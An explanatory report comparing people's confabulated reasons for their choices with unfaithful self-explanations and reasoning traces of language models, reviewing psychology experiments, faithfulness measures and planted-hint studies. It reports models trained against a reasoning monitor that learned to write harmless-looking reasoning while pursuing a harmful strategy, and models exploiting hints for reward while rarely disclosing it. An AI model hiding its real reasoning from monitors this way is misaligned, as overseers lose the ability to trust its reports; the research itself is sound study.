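# Made-up reasons: how people and language models explain their own behavior

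## Made-up reasons in people and in language models

A self-explanation is a speaker's statement of why or how it produced some behavior. A shopper might explain why she picked one jar over another, a student how he solved an equation, or a chatbot why it recommended one treatment over another. People explain themselves often, and listeners mostly believe them. Since the 1970s, though, psychologists have collected cases in which the explanation is sincere and fluent but wrong. In these cases, the speaker gives a plausible reason, while an experiment shows that something else determined the choice.

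Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain their own answers when asked. Researchers who compared these explanations with the actual causes of the answers have found a similar pattern. An explanation may leave out the feature that decided the answer, or describe a method taught in school that the model did not use. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 research papers on models that write out their reasoning. They found that 21.7 percent of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the real computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

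### Nisbett and Wilson's thesis

The modern debate starts with *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review article in which the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, choices and solutions to problems. They were puzzled that people still answer questions about these processes so readily. Someone asked how they retrieved their mother's maiden name can say only that "it just came to me", yet the same person will immediately give a reason for taking a job. This raises the question of where that answer comes from, if not from observing the process.

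Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior by applying a causal theory, a general belief about what usually causes behavior of that kind. In their example, a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may never have observed their effect on his mood. He may have asked himself why anyone enjoys a party, come up with the obvious answer, and checked only that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Some causal theories are explicit rules of a culture ("I stopped because the light was changing"). Others are unspoken assumptions or lessons from past experience. When a person has no theory ready, a loose similarity of meaning between cause and effect may be enough to generate one.

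If people report what is plausible, they should overlook real causes that seem implausible and credit plausible factors that had no effect. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that when more people can hear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, each of them is less likely to help. Their participants insisted that the presence of others had made no difference, however the researchers phrased the question. The second error appeared when Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, yet 55 percent of them reported that it had lowered at least one rating.

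People are sometimes right about why they do or feel something. A man who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the punch. On this account, people's reports are accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. University admissions officers can say fairly well how they weigh the items in an applicant's folder, because their profession has rules about it. Nisbett and Wilson did not count this as introspection, because an officer could recite the same rules before opening the folder.

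They also accepted that people have a lot of private knowledge about their personal history, current sensations, focus of attention and intentions. They called this knowledge "content" and distinguished it from the process that turns content into a choice. The two are easy to confuse. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. His report of that intermediate result was true, but it didn't explain how he had recalled his uncle's name.

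Nisbett and Wilson's thesis went beyond their evidence, as they partly conceded. The factor they varied was often only one of several necessary causes, so participants who named a different cause may have named a more important one. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Because the experimenters asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, the studies could not show that people *never* have access to the mental process involved. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which factors would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Wilson later acknowledged that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

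Philosophers still disagree over what the studies are about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics of introspection have the wrong target, because a decision process is distinct from its psychological causes, and people who answer a "why" question are reasoning or remembering rather than introspecting. If this is correct, the studies would not show that introspection is untrustworthy. But it would not make people's explanations of their own behavior any more reliable, and listeners rely on those explanations.

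### Three meanings of "confabulation"

The usual name for a made-up reason of this kind is confabulation. Unfortunately the word has two other common uses.

The clinical sense of "confabulation" concerns false memories after brain damage. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient modeled on a real case. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he replies, falsely, that they are adopted. Henry is filling a gap in his memory with something that fits what he still knows, and he believes it. Some writers use the term only for amnesia, but *Confabulation and conversation* rejects that restriction in favor of a wider sense that includes delusions and healthy people.

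The second use of "confabulation" covers the false reasons healthy people give for their own choices and attitudes, which Nisbett and Wilson's studies made familiar. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) notes that people tend to offer considerations that would justify the attitude, and seldom a bare cause. For example, people explaining why they oppose harming innocents say that nobody should get hurt, and hardly ever say "my parents drummed it into me". These confabulations also tend to be *provoked*, meaning that the speaker had formed no belief about the reason until somebody asked.

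In artificial intelligence, "confabulation" usually means something else. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, applies it to false content that a model presents with confidence, which most people call hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for errors that persist however the model is run, as can happen when the training data lacked the relevant fact. On either definition, the typical case is a false statement about the world, such as an invented court ruling or a wrong date. A false statement about how the model reached its answer is a separate fault, because a model can get a date right and still misdescribe how it got there.

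The rest of this report uses only the second meaning and applies it to models as well as people. A confabulation is a false or ungrounded account of one's own behavior, given without intent to deceive. The definition includes ungrounded accounts because, as Bortolotti argues, a speaker with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. If Henry had guessed "30 years", he would have been right but would have had no basis for his answer.

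### Lies, partial truths and justifications

A liar knows the account is false, whereas a confabulator believes it. This distinction is harder to draw for models, because nobody can determine intent from a paragraph of text. But training can produce behavior that is closer to concealment than to confabulation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out a harmful strategy.

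An incomplete account can also be true. If a woman took a job for the salary and the short commute but mentions only the salary, she has reported a real cause. Her account becomes seriously misleading if the commute was the deciding factor. So an omission is evidence of confabulation only to the extent that the missing factor was decisive and the account credits something else.

Justifications are the hardest to tell apart from confabulations, because the words can be identical. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers faced four identical pairs of stockings, favored the right-most and cited its quality. Bortolotti imagines three of these shoppers, who all say they chose their pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia saw it as the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is true even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its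 position, so he confabulates. Swati was also swayed by position, but she took the question as a request for a good reason to choose such a pair and never claimed to be reporting a cause. Her reason is poor, since the pairs were identical, but she did not confabulate.

Questions to models are ambiguous in the same way. "Why is the answer 30?" is a request for a proof, while "How did you arrive at 30?" is a request for a report of what the model did. A model that gives the same tidy derivation in reply to both has answered the first question properly, but it may not have reported how it arrived at 30.

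### Plausible and faithful explanations

Computer scientists have two terms that describe what goes wrong in Roberto's case. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning the model used. A listener can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but its faithfulness depends on what drove the behavior, which the listener usually cannot see.

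Some explanations are both plausible and faithful, some are only one of these, and some are neither. Barez and colleagues describe a model that is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. It writes that the third side is 13, by the Pythagorean theorem, and that the sides add up to 30. If those steps produced the answer, the explanation is plausible and faithful. If the question also includes a false line stating that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, a model may copy the 32 and present it as the result of the same steps, without mentioning the line. That explanation is still plausible because it looks like a calculation, but it is unfaithful.

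An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a bystander says, "I stayed in my chair because four other people could hear it too." Latané and Darley's research suggests that this may well be true, but when they described their experiments to outsiders, the outsiders agreed that the presence of others would have no effect. If the bystander instead said, "I stayed in my chair because it was a Tuesday," the explanation would be neither plausible nor faithful.

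Barez and colleagues set a more exact standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They break this into four requirements. The stated steps must be relevant, so that changing one could change the answer. The answer must depend on those steps and not on some hidden factor behind them. The account must include every critical cause. The reasoning must be sound by the standards of logic or of its field. This last requirement fits poorly with the others because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. They do not require a list of every internal computation, only a correct outline of the causes that mattered.

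### How a language model produces text

What could a faithful explanation from a model be faithful *to*? The answer requires a few facts about the machinery.

A language model produces each word from its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has already written. Software splits this text into words and fragments of words and converts each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer revises them based on the preceding words, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". These internal numbers are called the model's activations. The model uses the activations from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

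The model acquires this ability through training, in which developers have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal settings to reduce its errors. NIST notes that such prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, then turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

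Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This is step-by-step text like the triangle calculation above, and it can influence the answer because it becomes part of the context. But the trace gives a single sequence of steps, while the model's layers compute along many routes at once. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3. A trace might describe counting how many times 3 goes into 24, while the model may be retrieving a memorized fact, matching an entry in the multiplication table for 8, and computing the division, all in parallel. The trace would describe at most one of these routes. Much of the direct evidence for parallel routes comes from smaller models, but Barez and colleagues expect larger models to work the same way because they share the same basic design.

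A language model produces a post-hoc explanation by running again after it has answered, with the answer now in its context. Eftekharizadeh (2026) writes in *What Would Falsify It?* that the information that explains the answer may exist somewhere inside the model, but nothing guarantees that the second computation uses it. The model could instead infer a plausible explanation from the answer alone, much as Nisbett and Wilson's party guest did.

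### Four conditions for the parallel

Several writers have applied Nisbett and Wilson's thesis to language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses confabulation in patients with brain lesions, then in healthy people, and then describes a "structural analog" of it in model output. It also claims that a model has no access to the causal mechanisms it describes. This claim is too strong, because Eftekharizadeh's experiments leave open whether models have such access. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) more cautiously draws the same comparison, noting that the mechanisms differ and that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process.

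Splitting the claimed parallel between people and language models into four conditions makes it testable. All four hold in the human cases that Nisbett and Wilson described.

1. *The real cause goes unmentioned.* To check this, a researcher must know the cause independently, and the easiest way is to plant it. Eftekharizadeh put a sentence in front of multiple-choice questions, stating that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In three small models the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then had to explain their answers, three of the four that he tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 percent. The condition clearly holds here. But silence about a cause fits two different stories: the computation behind the explanation may never have engaged the expert's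 opinion, or it may have used that opinion without naming it.

2. *A plausible account takes its place.* A speaker who says "I don't know" has also failed to mention the cause, but has not confabulated. Fluent models meet this condition so easily that it is weak evidence of a deeper likeness.

3. *The account comes from general theory.* Nisbett and Wilson inferred this from outsiders who had only read or heard a description of an experiment, and who predicted the same mistaken influences that the participants reported. The counterpart in a model would be the textbook version of a task, as when a model describes carrying the one although its internal route to the sum was partly a lookup. Only cases in which the general theory and the actual cause come apart can test this condition, since otherwise a borrowed account and an observed one read the same.

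4. *The speaker does not register the gap.* People who confabulate feel that they have looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that this confidence tracks how few, how noticeable and how plausible the candidate causes are, whether or not any of them was at work. For models there is no agreed sign of registering anything, and an apology will not do. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged the age of authors and then had to explain their errors once the truth was out. Their explanations blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, and some were full of self-criticism. Even so, the study treats these explanations as a genre of plausible text and not as a readout of the process behind the judgments. Better evidence would be a difference, in the model's behavior or in its activations, between the occasions when its stated reason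 is the real one and the occasions when it is not.

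## How researchers establish what actually caused an answer

To show that a self-explanation is false, researchers need evidence of the real cause that doesn't come from the explanation. They get this evidence in different ways for people and for models.

### Evidence about people

The most common method is random assignment. The experimenter randomly chooses which participants are exposed to a cue, such as Nisbett and Wilson's power saw, and compares the two groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference.

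Researchers can also keep a secret record of the choice. In studies of choice blindness, the experimenter notes which option a participant picked, swaps it for the rejected one, and asks for the reasons. A participant who misses the swap then gives reasons for a choice they did not make.

Researchers can also fit a statistical model to many choices by one person. If someone picks one apartment from each of dozens of pairs with different rents and commutes, researchers can estimate roughly how much each attribute counts and compare these estimates with the weights the person states.

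Brain lesions provide a fourth kind of evidence. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter can then show an instruction only to the half that does not control speech. The patient may obey and give some other reason, but the experimenter knows the speaking half never saw the instruction.

### Evidence about models

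Researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like, restoring the same settings and context each time. They can't return a person to the same state, because the person forms a memory of being asked the first time. The model's answers still vary because the software picks each word partly at random, so researchers count how often each answer comes up.

Researchers can then change one feature of the question and count the answers again. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man and the other a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Across 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the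 time. In both versions, its explanations cited age, skills and character but never mentioned gender.

Matton and colleagues also turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each concept in a question, they measured how much the probabilities of the model's answers shifted when they changed or removed it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing shifts. They also counted how often the model's explanations presented that concept as a cause. The score, which they call faithfulness, is the correlation between the two measures. In one medical question about a patient who had collapsed, the concept with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was her mental state on arrival, at 0.32. The explanations never mentioned it, though nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

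Researchers can also intervene inside the model, and the standard technique is activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a grammatical example. "The manager" should continue with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers run the model on the plural phrase and save the activation of one component. They then run it on the singular phrase, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If "are" becomes more likely, the component helps to determine the verb. Finding information about the plural in the activations would not show this, because the model might never use it.

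Finally, researchers can create the cause themselves, by fine-tuning a model to choose according to attribute weights they have picked.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A cue's effect across a group | Which individuals it moved |
| Secret record of the choice | That the reasons concern a choice the person did not make | Why the person made the real choice |
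| Model fitted to many choices | One person's average attribute weights | The cause of any single choice |
| Brain lesion | What information the speaking part of the brain lacked | Whether healthy people explain themselves in the same way |
| Rerunning the same input | How often the model gives each answer | What drives those answers |
| Changing one feature | The feature's effect on that input | How the model used the feature |
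| Altering activations | That a component contributes to the answer | Whether other components can do the same job |
| Fine-tuning in a preference | A cause the researchers know in advance | Whether the original model behaves alike |

### Group effects and individual cases

Suppose that 40 of 100 people choose a jar of jam with a "bestseller" sticker, while only 25 of another 100 choose it without the sticker. Ignoring sampling error, the sticker raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The totals would be the same whether the sticker led 15 people to choose the jam and changed no one else's choice, or led 40 to choose it and put off 25 others who would have chosen it without the sticker.

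In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how much such data can reveal. The share of people who would choose the jar only with the sticker is at least the difference between the two rates, here 15 percent. It is at most the smaller of the share who choose the jar with the sticker (40 percent) and the share who do not choose it without the sticker (75 percent). So the sticker won over between 15 and 40 people in every 100, and the data cannot narrow that range without a further assumption. If all 40 buyers insist that they would have bought the jar anyway, at least 15 of them are wrong, but the experimenter cannot identify any of them. If the sticker never puts anyone off, exactly 15 are wrong and the other 25 are right.

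Suppose a model screens one loan application 20 times and rejects it 18 times. Researchers then delete a line about a missed payment and run the application another 20 times, and the model rejects it 6 times. The rejection rate for this application alone has fallen from 90 to 30 percent. If the explanations for the 18 rejections never mention the missed payment, they leave out something that strongly affected the decision in this case. A human study with one answer per participant can't show that a particular person's explanation made such an omission.

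Even so, the result is about the application, not individual runs. If the rates are again taken as exact, Tian and Pearl's formula implies that the missed payment was decisive in 12 to 14 of the 18 rejections, and that the other 4 to 6 would have happened anyway. To find out which rejections were which, researchers would have to replay each run with the same random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to do this, in which a word in the original text changes only if the edit made it less likely relative to some alternative. Whether the missed payment counts as decisive in a particular run therefore depends partly on that rule.

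Averaging over many cases can hide what caused the answer in any one of them. A mention of gender could help one applicant and hurt another, leaving an average effect near zero. Matton and colleagues therefore estimated effects for each question separately. Because they were limited to 50 responses per question, they used a statistical model that also drew on related questions to make the estimates more stable.

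### How these methods go wrong

Removing one feature at a time fails when several causes are each enough to produce the answer. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Similarly, a model may reject a loan application that lists a missed payment and no income, even if researchers delete either line. An explanation that truthfully cites the missed payment will then look like confabulation. Researchers can remove features in combination, or add each one alone to an otherwise sound application, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A similar problem arises inside a model, where backup components can take over when researchers disable the main one.

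An edit also changes more than the factor being tested. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that deleting a comma can be enough to change a model's answer. Part of the shift after any edit may therefore come from the new wording, so researchers need to know how much answers change after an edit that should not matter.

Some edited inputs make no sense. Matton and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write their counterfactual inputs, and they published some of its failures. In one, it deleted the ultrasound finding of a mass but left the question about what "this adnexal mass" came from. In another, it removed the word "man" to hide a patient's gender but left "he" in a later sentence. It also listed a patient's symptoms and his reason for the visit as separate concepts, although both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea,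 so nobody could change one without changing the other.

Once researchers know what caused an answer, they still have to decide whether the explanation mentions it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic ways of doing this on 10,276 reasoning traces in which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4 percent of the traces. When a panel of three language models also checked the traces the list had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, used alone as a stricter judge, found acknowledgments in 69.7 percent.

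The gap was widest for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. The list and panel counted 97.3 percent of those traces as acknowledging the hint, while Claude counted 53.9 percent. Young attributes the disagreement to two standards, one that counts any trace mentioning the hint and one that counts only traces presenting it as a reason for the answer. A model can mention in its trace that a professor favors option B and then present B as the result of an independent calculation. The second standard is closer to what "faithful" means, but it requires more judgment from the coder. The choice of coder also changed the ranking of models, and one fell from first place to seventh. Percentages from studies with different coders are therefore not comparable.

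A weakness of tools for looking inside a model is that they often study a substitute. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "replacement model" to imitate the original with more readable parts, because a single unit in the original often responds to many unrelated concepts. Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. For any one prompt, they could add corrections that made the outputs match exactly, but they acknowledge that two systems can produce the same output by different mechanisms.

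Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered the original model's activations and checked whether the predicted changes followed. They mostly did, with some deviations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this test as the best standard available, since a badly misleading substitute model would tend to predict effects that never appear. But it argues that the test only reduces the problem, because the features that researchers alter still come from the substitute.

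### Influence and process

Researchers can test a claim about influence, such as "I rejected the application because of the missed payment", by changing the input. The same test may not work for a claim about process, such as "I added up the risk factors and compared the total with a threshold". In the earlier example of 24 ÷ 3, changing 24 to 27 changes the answer whether the model retrieves it from memory or computes it, so researchers can't tell from the change which one the model did.

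*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of medical question answering, deletes a concept from a clinical case and records whether the model's answer changes. The study calls this a test of sensitivity, not a method for finding mechanisms. To test a claim about how the model reached its answer, researchers have to find the intermediate steps in its activations and alter them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

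### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state must meet to count as introspective.

The first criterion is accuracy, which means the description must be true. The second is grounding, which means the description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model", after the standard design for such systems. This is accurate but not grounded, because the model says it as a result of training, without inspecting its own architecture. The same is true of Nisbett and Wilson's admissions officer if he recites his profession's rules and they happen to match what he did.

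The third criterion is internality. The state must affect the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. A model might correctly conclude from its own bizarre earlier replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, but anyone else reading the conversation could have concluded the same.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent its internal state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The sentence is accurate and grounded, but before writing "love", the model had not represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

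Lindsey tests grounding by concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept, ask the model about its internal state, and compare its reply with replies from runs without the injection. To test the fourth criterion, Lindsey asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Injecting the concept "love" may make the model more likely to say "love", but that alone would not make it answer "yes" to this question. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence. The criteria also concern states, whereas most self-explanations are about causes. Correctly reporting an injected concept does not show that the model knows whether the concept changed one of its answers.

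### Self-consistency checks

Most users and many researchers can see only a model's text. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) presents checks that need only this text. In one example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, judges that a candidate with a biology degree is a poor fit for a senior software job. The researchers ask it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would say yes to the candidate. The model changes the degree to computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier request cannot influence the answer. If the model now says yes, its explanation passes the check.

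Madsen and colleagues ran two similar checks, in which the model either listed the words it needed for its answer or blacked them out itself. If the explanation is faithful, the model should no longer be able to answer once those words are gone. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were consistently faithful only when it judged whether film reviews were positive. Its word lists did well on two other tasks but poorly on film reviews. The researchers concluded that users cannot trust self-explanations in general. They add that a failed check does not prove that a model cannot explain itself faithfully, since another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

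Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind only compare a model's outputs with each other. Faithful explanations should be consistent, but consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, because separate processes could produce an answer and an explanation that happen to agree. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

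*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input shifts a model's answers, researchers have learned that its reasoning depends on that input. This is right about influence, but it does not answer the objection about process or show where the model's explanation came from. Llama 2 could have suggested a computer science degree because any recruiter would, using a causal theory that happens to fit its own behavior. Madsen and colleagues allow for this possibility and would still count the explanation as faithful.

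The résumé check also has a limit. It shows that the model accepts a candidate with a computer science degree, but not that the biology degree was *the* reason for the rejection, since ten more years of experience might have changed the answer too. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models' suggested edits often sound right to people but do not always change the prediction. They addressed this by generating many varied edits and keeping one that does. This gives users a true statement about what would change the model's answer, but the statement is reliable because the edit was tested, and it would be just as reliable if the model had been guessing.

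## Planted influences that explanations leave out

Much of the evidence that people and models misreport their reasons comes from one type of experiment, in which researchers add a cue, show that it changes what people or models choose, and check whether the explanations mention it. Researchers usually pick a cue that sounds like a poor reason, such as an item's place in a row or somebody else's guess, because a person or model that explains its choices with plausible-sounding reasons should leave it out.

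### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson found the most famous example by accident. They had set up what looked like a consumer survey in stores, hoping to influence passersby through the smell of the clothing. That failed, but they noticed that the position of the garments mattered. In one version, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and explained their choice.

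*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes figures showing that 12 percent of people chose the leftmost pair, 17 percent the second, 31 percent the third and 40 percent the rightmost. That works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, and chance would produce a spread this uneven less than 2 percent of the time.

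According to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the shoppers cited features such as the knit, elasticity and sheerness, although the pairs did not differ in any of these. Nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad.

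Conclusions about any one shopper are harder to draw. Tian and Pearl's reasoning, from the previous section, gives a range. A pair attracted 21 people when it was on the far right and 6 when it was on the far left. If those rates are exact, at least 15 of the 21 people who chose the right-most pair would have passed over the same pair on the far left, and perhaps all 21 would have. So if they meant that position made no difference, most of them were wrong, but we can't tell which ones. The six who chose the left-most pair may have been right to deny that position affected their choice.

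Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that even a typical shopper's denial could be correct. People tend to look along a row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before it and switches whenever the new pair is no worse, she will end up choosing the last of several identical pairs. She has judged quality throughout, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. They argue that to show an unconscious influence, the interviewers needed to ask shoppers about the comparison rule, but the interviewers never did.

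This argument supports the shoppers' denials more than it supports their explanations. Someone who says "I chose this pair because it was sheerer" leaves out the tie-breaking rule, without which she might have chosen a different pair. The rule also can't explain every choice. If everyone had seen the pairs as equal and applied the rule strictly, all 52 would have chosen the right-most pair, but 31 did not. Some may have perceived differences that weren't there, as Bortolotti's Sylvia did.

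Position effects can also depend on which hand a person uses. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, participants in a mock shop wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which steered them toward using a particular hand. Those who used their right hand took 62 percent of their items from the right-most of four identical rows, while those who used their left hand took 63 percent from the left-most. They were picking up goods, not judging quality, so the result may not explain the stocking choices. But it shows that position effects can have different causes.

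The effect also depends on the setting. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that people preferred the right-most item only in a specific spatial arrangement. The psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets took 52 percent of items from the middle of three rows. These findings rule out a general law that people prefer things on the right, but they matter less for the argument about explanations, which only requires that position affected the shoppers who explained their choices.

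A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article raises a different problem, which is that the stockings were identical. Shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, so almost any reason they gave would be wrong. The commentary compares this to testing color vision in dim light, since people might report their reasons accurately when they have some. This is a fair warning against generalizing from the stockings, but the nightgown results partly address it. The nightgowns differed from one another, so shoppers could have had real reasons for preferring one, yet position still affected their choices and nobody mentioned it.

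### Cues that people remembered

Nisbett and Wilson also planted cues. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight cues, the average frequency of the target word doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

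When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. To check whether these students had recognized a real influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They estimated how many students the cue had influenced from how many more gave the target word with the cue than without it, then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244 percent. At 244 percent, more than two students reported an influence for each one the cue had probably affected. The individual ratios are rough, since a 10-point effect among 81 students means only a handful of influenced people per word. Still, a student's report of being influenced seems to have been poor evidence that the cue had affected that student.

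A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier provides a more direct test. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning.

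Maier first showed some participants a hint he had found to be useless, a weight twirled on a cord. They all said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. This casts doubt on the correct reports too. The participants who named the real hint may have picked the most plausible recent event, which was the swinging cord only because Maier had not shown them the twirling.

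### Hints in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied this design to language models, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They used questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and had models write out their reasoning before answering. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. In others, they suggested an answer and attributed it to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

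The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, whereas the shoppers explained a choice they had already made. In most later studies of planted hints, the models also wrote their reasoning traces before answering. A trace can help produce the answer, so leaving out a hint is more like omitting a step from one's working than misremembering a cause.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and gave them to two models trained to write long reasoning traces. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The six types of hint included a suggested answer, a visual pattern, a clue in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged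 it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also examined whether training could make models' traces more faithful. Rewarding models for the outcome of their reasoning helped somewhat, but the improvement leveled off. When such training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, their use of the hints was disclosed in their traces less than 2 percent of the time.

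Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The study used 498 questions and six types of hint. It had 41,832 runs, enough to ask each model every question once without a hint and once with each type. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7 percent of the time, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 percent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

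The higher figures may mean that newer models are more open than the two Chen and colleagues tested, or that the studies counted acknowledgments differently. Young's comparison of coding methods, described in the previous section, showed how much the counting method can change both the percentages and the ranking of models.

### What the trace mentions and the reply omits

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), uses the same experiments to examine the reply that a user sees after the model has finished its trace. This reply is closer to the shoppers' reports than the trace is. Young searched the trace and the reply for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

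| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and reply | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

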